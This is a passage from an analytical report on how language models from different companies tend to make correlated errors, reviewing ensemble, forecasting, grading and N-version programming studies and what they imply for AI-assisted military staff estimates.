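All three models in the same study overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Three staff sections using them would all tend to expect too many events to happen.

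Zhang's stock-trading study reports a still higher correlation of 0.96, but the models usually recommended "buy", which makes such a high figure almost inevitable. Two people who always said "buy" would have a correlation of 1 even if they had nothing else in common. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of their calls and give opposite calls only 2% of the time. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their errors differ on 2% of calls. Unrelated errors would differ on 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The correlation is therefore 1 − 0.02/0.48, or about 0.96.

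Zhang's sample also leaves out some disagreements, such as when one model said "sell" and another said "hold". It includes only the occasions when all three models said either "buy" or "sell" about the same stock, 177 of them with a known result. DeepSeek said "sell" in 27.5% of all its calls and Claude in 1.8%, so the models differed more than the 0.96 figure suggests. The study is good evidence that the models share a lean towards buying, at least for 24 mostly technology stocks over nine months, but weak evidence about how alike their reasoning is.

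The strongest study of judgements of degree is *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. All three models gave marks closer to the middle of the range than the staff did. When the staff put two assignments ten points apart, the models put them only about three points apart. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were unrelated.

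Every model's error depends on the same human mark, a problem that also distorts Spiro's figure, so this team removed the mark's influence statistically. This lowered the correlation between the models' errors from at least 0.90 to between 0.74 and 0.78, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Even the lower figure may count some good judgements as errors, because a human marker could have been too harsh on an essay that all three models scored fairly.

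Averaging the three models' marks came close to matching the best model's agreement with human markers at all three universities, but never exceeded it. The best model was GPT-5.4 at Cambridge and Claude at the other two. Corsi and colleagues describe averaging as insurance. It could similarly help a headquarters that doesn't know which model will do best on its next problem.

They also marked 165 of the assignments five times with each model, and each model gave almost the same marks every time. If three staff sections use one model and ask it the same question in similar words, their errors may therefore overlap almost completely. A headquarters would be comparing a mixed panel with those three sections, whereas most of these studies compare it with an ideal panel of independent judges. In Kohli's test, a second company's model would have been right on about 41% of the questions that the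 first got wrong, well below the 68% expected if their errors were unrelated. The second model is still a useful check if someone investigates the disagreements.

### Mixed panels that beat their best member

There is a mathematical reason why averages often beat the typical member and may still lose to the best one. For any set of numerical forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average.

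Suppose two models put the probability of an attack at 60% and 90%, and the attack happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast is 75%, with a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15 points that separate each forecast from the average. Whenever the forecasts differ, the average forecast has a smaller squared error than the models do on average, but here it is much worse than the better model's forecast. The average forecast can beat the best model only if the forecasts differ a lot and are of similar quality.

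In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at Mantic, a London company, combined forecasts from five models on 113 questions about events in 2025. On their scale, a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding a third model, which had extra training on forecasting questions, gained about 2.7 points.

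The best combination of five forecasts used two from that specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 made the result 1.7 points worse, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini made it less than 0.1 points worse. Grok 4 was third best on its own, but its forecasts were less similar to the others'. The models worked from research that the team had gathered in advance, so the gain probably came from differences between the models rather than in their evidence.

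This is encouraging for anyone who wants to mix models, but the gains are small. The team also picked the best of 101 possible combinations using the same 113 questions on which it reports the scores, which favours lucky combinations, and it gives no margins of error. Hindsight may also have inflated the result in *From Small to Large*, where the best committee of four models scored 89.4%, 1.1 points above the best single model, but was chosen from 495 possible committees.

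*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) reports larger gains from a procedure that chooses models that complement each other. On one test, the chosen models reached 49.8% accuracy, compared with 38.0% for the best single model. On another, the gain was smaller, 81.2% against 78.6%. Kohli also cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of small models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. These results show that mixing models can help, but they do not show that any three well-known models will give independent opinions.

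Averaging a panel's forecasts sometimes helps little because its members are already accurate. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and averaging their forecasts barely improved on the typical model. The best model was about as accurate as the bookmakers' odds. Good forecasters miss the same upsets, so their agreement doesn't show that they share a blind spot.

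Accuracy can also matter more than having models that make different errors. Kim's team simulated employers who used models to choose among applicants. Employers using the newest model from each of five companies hired better applicants, by the team's hand ratings, than employers using models picked at random, even though the newest models' errors were more alike. A headquarters that replaced a good model with a worse one just to have a different supplier could easily end up with worse estimates.

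### Why different companies' models err alike

The usual explanation for correlated errors is that the companies all train their models on large parts of the public internet. *RAL2M* (2026) attributes the errors to this overlap in training text. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can seldom test it because companies rarely publish their training data. If it is right, an error that is common in public writing about a weapon or an army will turn up in every company's model. *RAL2M* also warns that several weaker models with the same fault can outvote a stronger one.

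Spiro goes further and suggests that models inherit people's biases from that text. Across five subjects, including economics and technology, the models were most overoptimistic about the same subjects as human forecasters were before ChatGPT appeared (correlation 0.87). But five subjects is a very small sample, and technology had only 16 questions from that period. The same outcomes also determined both sets of errors, so a run of unexpected failures in technology would have made both people and models look overoptimistic.

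Later stages of training may make models' errors even more similar. After learning from text, most models are trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Goel's team found a stronger link between accuracy and similar mistakes in models with this further training. The models' internal design seems to matter less. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, and Goel and colleagues conclude from a preliminary analysis that using a different design may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

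Kohli compared the panel's accuracy with that of a simulated panel whose members erred independently. Question difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap, or 14% with a finer breakdown. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would miss any question that is easy for people but hard for every model.

Manrique and colleagues looked at the ten questions that the most models got wrong and found ordinary causes. Two questions referred to a government resolution that the models had not received. One depended on a court ruling issued after their training. Others had "both" or "none" as the right answer, but the models tended to choose a specific option, and one question was faulty.

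The first two causes have close military counterparts, such as the September bridge inspection that never reached the document store. Some of the apparent similarity between models comes from their lacking the same information, which is much easier to fix than their training.

### Newer models and military questions

None of these studies tested models on the questions a military staff answers. Spiro's question set comes closest because it includes geopolitics, but the correlation of 0.77 covers all subjects together. The correlation on staff questions could be higher or lower. For example, public text about a particular bridge is scarce, so models' guesses about it might err in different directions, or the models might all use the same textbook figure for bridges of that type.

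The models in these studies are also becoming dated. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, and Corsi's team did its marking in March 2026. If the trend that Kim's and Goel's teams found has continued, the leading models of late 2026 make fewer mistakes than these did, and a larger share of those mistakes are common to all of them. It is unclear whether the trend has continued, but a headquarters can check for its own purposes by putting the same past questions to each model it might use.

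A recent forecasting study suggests including the document sources in that test. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four web search services returned for 150 questions that were still open in September 2026, then gave the saved results to four models. The services returned largely different pages for the same questions. Changing the search service altered a model's average squared error by as much as 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. The study doesn't show that the errors became independent, and it covers only a single two-week batch of questions. But where the models trailed the betting market most, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to information the models never received as to information they misread.

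## Building real differences into the estimates

If tests show that a headquarters' estimates tend to be wrong together, its designer can try to make them differ. An ensemble is a set of models or estimators whose answers are combined, and its error diversity is the degree to which its members are wrong in different places or directions. Changes range from asking the same model again, which takes almost no effort, to having officers work from raw reports, which takes hours. The easiest changes mostly affect how an estimate reads and have little effect on its errors.

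### How different errors cancel

In 1995, Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published the formula applied earlier to two forecasts of an attack, writing about groups of neural networks. The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members' forecasts minus their spread, which is the average squared distance of those forecasts from the group's average.

Suppose a brigade has 10 days of supply, and three sections estimate 7, 12 and 14. Their squared errors are 9, 4 and 16, which average 9.67. The estimates average 11, and their squared distances from 11 are 16, 1 and 9, which average 8.67. The squared error of the average is therefore 9.67 − 8.67 = 1, so the average is off by one day. The table compares these estimates with three other sets.

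| Estimates (truth is 10) | Average | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 12, 14 | 11 | 9.67 | 8.67 | 1 |
| 6.5, 7, 7.5 | 7 | 9.17 | 0.17 | 9 |
| 11, 16, 18 | 15 | 33.67 | 8.67 | 25 |
| 7, 12, 26 | 15 | 89.67 | 64.67 | 25 |

The near-identical estimates of 6.5, 7 and 7.5 days are slightly better individually than the estimates of 7, 12 and 14 days, but their average is off by three days because they all err in the same direction.

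The formula follows from simple algebra. Call the true value t, the average of the estimates m and any one estimate x. The error x − t is the sum of (x − m) and (m − t), so

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

Averaging this over all the estimates removes the middle term, because the distances above and below the average cancel. The members' average squared error is therefore the spread of their estimates plus the squared error of the average estimate.

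A designer can calculate the spread without knowing the truth, but a large spread doesn't prove that the checks are real. Spread helps only if it doesn't come from making the members less accurate, as the last two rows show. Estimates of 11, 16 and 18 have the same spread as 7, 12 and 14, but all three are too high, by an average of five days. Replacing the 14 with a wild guess of 26 makes the spread seven times larger and the average much worse.

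Differences between estimates also help in checks that don't involve averaging, because they prompt someone to ask questions. The next table lists the main ways to create these differences, ordered by how large a change each one makes.

| Change | What differs afterwards | Faults the estimates can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one model again | Chance variation in the answer | The model's beliefs, its instructions and its documents |
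| Give the model different roles | Tone, emphasis and some of the topics | The model's beliefs and its documents |
| Write different instructions | What the model has to consider | The model's beliefs and its documents |
| Use different document stores | The evidence | The model's beliefs and any source behind both stores |
| Use different models | Some facts and some reasoning | Documents, instructions and common training text |
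| Use calculators, simulation or optimisation | The way of reaching the answer | The input figures |
| Have people work from raw reports | Reading and judgement | The reports, doctrine and the commander's order |

### Asking the same model again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question again, called resampling, can produce a different answer. Resampling requires only more computing time. If the answers disagree, the model is probably unreliable on that question, but answers that agree may still be wrong.

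In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models from the Qwen and Llama families trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question. If all 15 meant the same as the original, they called the error self-consistent. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Resampling can therefore expose a smaller share of the mistakes larger models make.

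Tan and colleagues also tested a standard method that treats variation between answers as a sign of error. They measured how often it gave a wrong answer a higher error score than a correct one, a test on which guessing would get 50%. With a small Llama model on science questions, the method got 88% for errors that varied and 46% for self-consistent errors.

A second model did better at exposing these errors. A larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a Qwen model kept repeating a wrong answer. That is much more encouraging than the exam results described earlier, but a match counted only if the second model gave the same wrong answer every time, not just most of the time. These are also old models, so the 9.6% may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

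*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes mathematically when it helps to train programs repeatedly on the same data. It distinguishes errors due to chance in a particular run from errors due to gaps in the data. Repeating the training can remove the first kind, but removing the second generally requires more data. Suppose one vehicle record in 100 concerns a new type of fuel tanker. A random set of 100 records will include none of these 37% of the time, and every program trained on that set will then lack evidence about the tanker. Repeating the training doesn't change that risk, and reducing it to 1% takes about 460 records.

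The proofs concern training, but the distinction also applies to a trained model that answers from a document store. If the store lacks the September bridge inspection report, asking the model 15 times will not supply it.

### Different roles and instructions

A system prompt can tell a model to act as the logistics officer, and assigning a role like this clearly changes how the model writes. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier given a large number of posts and comments identified which of 43 assigned characters had written each one with 32.6% accuracy, compared with 2.3% for guessing. A commander who read estimates from three such characters could easily mistake them for the work of three officers.

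Giving one model different roles makes its errors only slightly less correlated. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had one model play a panel of five medical specialists. The error correlation was 0.690 between agents with the same role and 0.648 between agents with different roles. Under the formula for the effective number of estimates, five agents with the same role would be equivalent to 1.33 independent estimates, and five with different roles to 1.39.

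The panel was still useful. Its specialists listed possible diagnoses separately, challenged each other's lists and then voted. On 570 written cases, this process found 4 to 12 percentage points more of the correct diagnoses than a single answer from the same model, except with the smallest model, where it did worse. Sampling one model 35 times did not reproduce the gain. The measure was recall, the share of correct diagnoses that a list includes. It has no penalty for wrong diagnoses, so it favours a process that brings up more possibilities. Roles may therefore help a staff find something it has left out. A "logistics officer" might add fuel to a list of concerns, but would still take the consumption rate from the same faulty table.

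Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested something closer to a staff review. Three agents running on GPT-5.5 acted as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. They read the same claim and evidence, then debated for two rounds whether the evidence supported the claim. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.52 to 0.86, and three estimates with correlations in that range are equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.5 independent ones. In the second round, the agents mostly repeated arguments from the first. Judgements they made with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time.

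Ji then used an automatic method to improve the role prompts. Rewriting the sceptic's instructions raised accuracy by 5.8 points, and by 5.0 points in a repeat. But this rewrite was one of seven alternatives, and after Ji allowed for that, the first gain could have been luck. Of the 120 test items, 49 were answered wrongly under every set of prompts.

It is unclear whether the debate beat a single model. Across six sets of questions, the panel scored from 4.4 points lower to 8.5 points higher than a single agent, but that agent ran on a smaller model. When Ji used a stronger single model on the set where the panel had gained most, the panel scored 1.3 points lower than that model.

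Adding a role to a prompt takes little effort, but it can make the output worse. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, while irrelevant details in a role could lower performance by almost 30 points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help* (2026) also describes earlier findings on roles as mixed. A designer who uses a role should state the officer's job and leave out invented biographical details.

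Changing the rest of the instructions has done little better in tests. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. The prompts asked simply for a solution, for step-by-step reasoning, or for an unconventional approach. They then combined programs in groups of five by majority vote and compared the improvement with what was possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups that used one kind of prompt achieved 42% of the possible improvement, and groups with mixed prompts achieved 44%. Mixing models mattered much more, since groups from a single model achieved only 24%.

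The single-model groups were nevertheless more reliable overall, solving 94% of problems against 91% for the mixed-model groups. This is probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening, and so made up more of the single-model groups. Voting added little to programs that were already good.

All three kinds of prompt described the same problem, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when the instructions themselves are flawed. Separately written instructions could still fill a gap in a shared template, such as the missing question about the enemy's most dangerous action. But someone then has to maintain several templates and compare estimates that no longer have the same layout.

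### Different documents

Giving staff sections separate document stores can correct errors that changing the prompt can't. If operations relies on the March bridge report and logistics reads the engineers' own files, the two sections will disagree about the load limit, and someone can find out why.

The evidence that building in real differences helps is indirect. Ji's agents all had the same evidence, and Ji concludes that reliable gains may require different models or different evidence. The proofs by Cohen and colleagues also support this, because programs trained on separate data are unlikely to all lack the same information.

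A headquarters could build real differences into its estimates by keeping one current store of reports for everyone and letting some sections keep records they collect themselves, such as fuel receipts or engineers' inspections. The staff would compare those records with the shared figures before making a decision that depends on them. Dividing an existing store into three parts would not achieve this, because each section would see fewer reports, and one part might contain the only correct figure for a bridge.

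Keeping separate sources takes work, because somebody has to maintain each one and investigate the differences between them. It can also leave a correction where few people see it, as happened before the Minab strike. Two stores may still depend on one original report, as the agencies that relied on Curveball did, so the inventory has to cover both the stores and the original reports behind them.

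### Choosing models that fail differently

Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many wrong answers, so the supplier is a poor guide to whether two models will make different errors. Two papers from 2026 offer better ways to choose models.

Tieman and Markou looked for signs that two models produce their answers in similar ways, even when the answers differ in meaning. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to compare them. A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two similar texts take up less space when it compresses them together. If C is the compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

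[C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 700 bytes together, their distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. If they compress to 850 bytes together, the distance is 0.9, so they have less in common.

The length of the responses and the characters they use also affect this distance. To remove these effects, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again, and subtracted the part of the original distances that the shuffled ones predicted. They call the remainder "inferred generative-process diversity". It describes patterns in the text, not the computation inside a model.

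They then tested the 38 models on ten benchmarks, including difficult questions in science and mathematics. On all ten, pairs with a higher diversity score shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. The average correlation between the score and shared errors was −0.22, with a 95% range from −0.31 to −0.12, so the score is a weak but consistent guide. The correlation weakened to between −0.13 and −0.11 when they used better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once they held the diversity score fixed.

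The 38 models can form 501,942 different groups of five. For each benchmark, Tieman and Markou took the 200 groups with the highest diversity and compared them with other groups of similar accuracy. A group gave an answer only when at least three of its five members agreed on it.

| Per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Comparable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
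| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The diverse groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. The benefit to a headquarters therefore depends on how it combines the answers.

Diversity made less difference to the most dangerous kind of failure. In the diverse groups, all five members were wrong on only 0.4 fewer questions per 100. When all five were wrong, they seemed less likely to give the same wrong answer, but this could have been due to chance.

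The method needs no answer key, so a headquarters could use it to narrow down a long list of models before testing them. But Tieman and Markou tested it on short questions with fixed answers, not on agents using tools. They also found little diversity to exploit among models from 20 providers. If a headquarters already has scored answers to its own past questions, those are more direct evidence of which models fail together.

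Turkmen and colleagues use scored answers of that kind to choose models by joint information, which is how much a set of answers together reduces uncertainty about the truth. Suppose model A is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, model B always copies A, and model C is right on 70%, with errors unrelated to A's. B is more accurate than C but adds no information to A's answers. C agrees with A on 62% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, A is right only 63% of the time, so a commander who also has C's answers knows when to be more careful about A's.

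The method starts with the model that is most informative on its own, then repeatedly adds whichever model contributes the most new information. When errors are correlated, the set it picks differs from the set of most accurate models, though Turkmen and colleagues prove that the two would match if errors were independent.

They tested the joint-information method on true-or-false medical questions with 12 models. Picking by accuracy produced a group with four OpenAI models, whose errors were closely related. The joint-information method chose two OpenAI models and added Qwen, Kimi and Gemini. With five models, its error rate was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. A third method, which rewarded accuracy but penalised any similarity between answers, did worse than both. It quickly added two models that were right only about two-thirds of the time, and its error rate levelled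 off at about 17.3%.

The gain is seven fewer errors per 1,000 questions, which would rarely justify much expense. On a broader set of exam questions, groups of six models chosen by joint information had an error rate of 14.1%, against 14.9% for the six most accurate models. The gain was modest on film reviews, where all the models were highly accurate and their errors were closely correlated.

Combining too many models increased errors. Turkmen and colleagues used past questions to learn which answer was most likely for each pattern of yes and no votes. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, more than the 8,000 questions available to learn from, so many patterns were rare or absent. With all 13 models, the error rate on the exam questions rose to about 17.1%. A headquarters with only a few hundred past questions should choose models from a short list and combine their answers with a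 simple rule.

Each extra model also needs a contract, security approval and testing, though the software may be easy to change. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental tool for producing courses of action, whose designers can swap components without rebuilding the system.

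### Calculators, simulations and people

A supply calculator works out its answer differently from a language model. Suppose a brigade has 3 million litres of fuel and 200 vehicles, each burning 1,500 litres a day in deep mud. The calculator multiplies 200 by 1,500 and divides the stock by the result, which gives 10 days. It has no training text, so it will not get the total wrong by drawing on a figure from a similar operation, as a language model might.

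A simulation would move the vehicles hour by hour, with random breakdowns and blocked roads, and repeat the operation thousands of times to show how widely the result could vary. Optimisation software searches for the best plan within stated limits. If the brigade needs 300,000 litres a day and its roads can carry only 250,000, the software will find no workable schedule, but a language model might still write a schedule that looks convincing.

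The case for these tools is based more on how they work than on measured error correlations. They also give wrong answers when their inputs are wrong. If the reference table puts consumption at 1,000 litres, the calculator will show 15 days of supply. A language model that uses a calculator can avoid arithmetic mistakes and still enter the wrong rate, so someone should enter the important figures from a separate source. Simulation and optimisation take longer to set up, and specialists have to keep their assumptions up to date.

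Having people work from raw reports removes more of what the estimates have in common. An officer who reads the engineers' measurements and the drivers' fuel receipts doesn't depend on the model, its instructions or its summaries, if the officer finishes before seeing the model's answer. In Kohli's tests of judging pairs of sentences, ten people were worth about twice as many independent votes as nine models. The ratio may differ for staff tasks, but the result is a reason to keep some human estimates.

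The main drawback is the time this takes. If an officer needs two hours to trace and check a judgement, a section could do it for the bridge's load limit and a few other judgements that would change the plan, but not for hundreds of statements in a running estimate. Officers working this way can still believe the same false report, follow the same doctrine or misread the same order.

### Knight and Leveson's warning

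Software engineers tested the value of separate human work long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped different teams would make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson report the 1986 experiment mentioned earlier in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The 27 programmers were students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, and were told not to discuss the task. Their programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

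Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the faults were subtle mistakes in geometry. A program could check whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results when the computer rounded the numbers. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and programs from different universities shared some of them. The students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem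 were hardest.

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the student programming too casual. In their view, a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes such a process, with explicit requirements for diversity and rules to isolate the teams. The critics also cited their own six-program experiment, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

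In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not published a test of whether their programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson also argued that the longer specification in the rival experiment had prescribed many of the algorithms, leaving the programmers less room to differ. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs, which also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures, even though it used methods close to the critics' own and had one of the critics on its team.

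Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. Their critics may have been right that a more careful process would reduce common faults, but they had not shown this with a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson also had not claimed that N-version programming was useless. In their reply, they report that single programs failed on about 700 tests in a million, while groups of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, groups of three would have failed on about one. Voting made the system much more reliable, but far less reliable than the usual calculation, which assumes independence, would suggest.

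Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that experiments cannot establish independence where the required reliability is extremely high. By the rule given earlier for seeded errors, demonstrating that joint failures occur less than once in a million cases would take about three million trials with no joint failure.

When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, at least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. Using agents from different companies did not prevent this. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. One common mistake was to draw a circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

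Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. It was most useful against bad programs, since the worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so a user who could identify one of them would not have needed a vote.

Knight and Leveson advise against relying on chance to produce diversity. They note that hardware designers look for ways that supposedly separate parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent those failures. For the outdated bridge report, that would mean sending someone to inspect the piers before paying for a third language model.

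## Deciding between one model and several sources

Each source a headquarters keeps separate takes staff time, and most of the headquarters' judgements don't justify that time. A shared model also has advantages, and it is the better choice for many decisions.

### The case for one model

If a model is right more often than the officers, each section that uses it makes fewer mistakes. In the Air Force experiment described earlier, evaluators judged the best AI tool's courses of action viable about twice as often as the human planners'.

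A shared model can also give the sections a consistent picture. Suppose the operations section counts 200 vehicles and the logistics section counts 180 because it leaves out those under repair. The staff may spend an hour finding out that the sections differ only in which vehicles they count.

One system is easier to secure and test than three. By the rule given earlier, testers need about 300 seeded errors, with none missed, to show that a system misses fewer than 1% of them, so they would need about 900 for three systems. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that faults may be easier to find and remove when every outcome can be traced to one algorithm.

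Speed also matters. In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) contrast decision cycles of 24 to 72 hours with AI agents that would revise a war plan overnight and show officers the new risks in the morning.

Faster work would allow smaller command posts, which are harder to find and hit. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, Benjamin Jensen points to the command posts that Russia lost in Ukraine because they were large and stayed in one place. This vulnerability is a serious argument against adding people to a headquarters to provide independent checks.

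*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) makes the fullest case for smaller staffs. It describes three designs built around AI agents. In the Networked Staff, each section keeps a small team and has its own agent. In the Relational Staff, clusters of agents write rival plans and the commander chooses between them. In the Adaptive Staff, a small team steers agents that keep revising the plan as reports come in. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude scored each design against three Chinese campaigns.

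| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.4 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer conclude that the Adaptive Staff is the best design and that smaller staffs produced more workable options than larger traditional ones, and did so faster. The scores can't support the comparison with traditional staffs, because no traditional staff was scored. The models also judged written descriptions, not staffs at work. The Adaptive Staff's overall score of 4.39 is doubtful too, since its three campaign scores average 4.23.

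The study also shares a weakness with this kind of headquarters, because all three models received the same prompts and drew on the same collection of more than 200 texts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence. The significance test treats each design's 90 scores as independent, but they are repeated answers from those three models. Jensen and Strohmeyer also discussed the results with officers in three workshops of about ten people each, and they call the results "only illustrative".

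The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office funded the study, according to CSIS's summary page, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan system the team used. These ties are a reason to want an outside test, though they don't make the conclusions wrong. The study recommends trials of competing designs with external evaluation.

Arguments for smaller staffs do not necessarily support using one model, because the agents in any of the three designs could run on different models and use different documents. However, Jensen and colleagues expect agents with "access to similar knowledge" to reach distinct views because their perspectives and incentives differ. The tests of assigned roles described earlier suggest that these differences would make the agents' errors only slightly less correlated.

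Wilcox and Metcalf think it is too early to reorganise staffs around AI agents. They cite an Army War College experiment in which language models could not calculate reliably, reason about terrain or remember earlier work. That objection has weakened as models have improved, but the objection from shared errors applies even to good models.

### How a better algorithm can leave a group worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a more accurate algorithm can lower the quality of a group's decisions even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in a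 random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses last gets the algorithm's second choice. That firm's own evaluator would have judged the candidates independently and might have picked out a good one whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Assume that rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula that multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If the factor is 0.5 for a firm's own evaluator and 0.46 for the algorithm, the evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

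| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and get 6.18, although they would have got 6.21 if both had used their own evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some algorithm will have this effect whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm that chooses last does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

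The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' own evaluators. If one firm uses it, the other does better with its own evaluator, which provides an independent opinion. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the other firm would do equally well with either. At that point, a firm that shares the algorithm with its rival does as well as one that uses its own evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. Both firms would do better if they gave up the algorithm and used their own evaluators, because each would face a weaker rival. If the algorithm then improves slightly more, each firm has a reason to keep it, even though both would still be better off without it.

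The losses in the hiring examples are small. In one with three candidates, sharing the algorithm leaves the firms about 4% worse off. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the loss disappears. Under some patterns of error, sharing makes no difference. In one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

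In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss in a more general version of the model. When firms choose their own sources and none can gain by switching, their hires are worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The proof requires, roughly, that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without this condition, the loss has no limit. An outdated bridge report violates the condition because it ranks a damaged bridge above a sound one every time someone reads it.

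### Who gains from a shared algorithm

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market with many firms and applicants, where applicants also prefer some firms to others. If the firms judge independently and extreme errors are rare enough, they hire almost only the best applicants as the number of firms grows. This is because an applicant needs just one high estimate to get a job, and the highest of many estimates separates strong applicants from weak ones well. If the firms share an algorithm, adding firms doesn't help, because each applicant still gets only one estimate.

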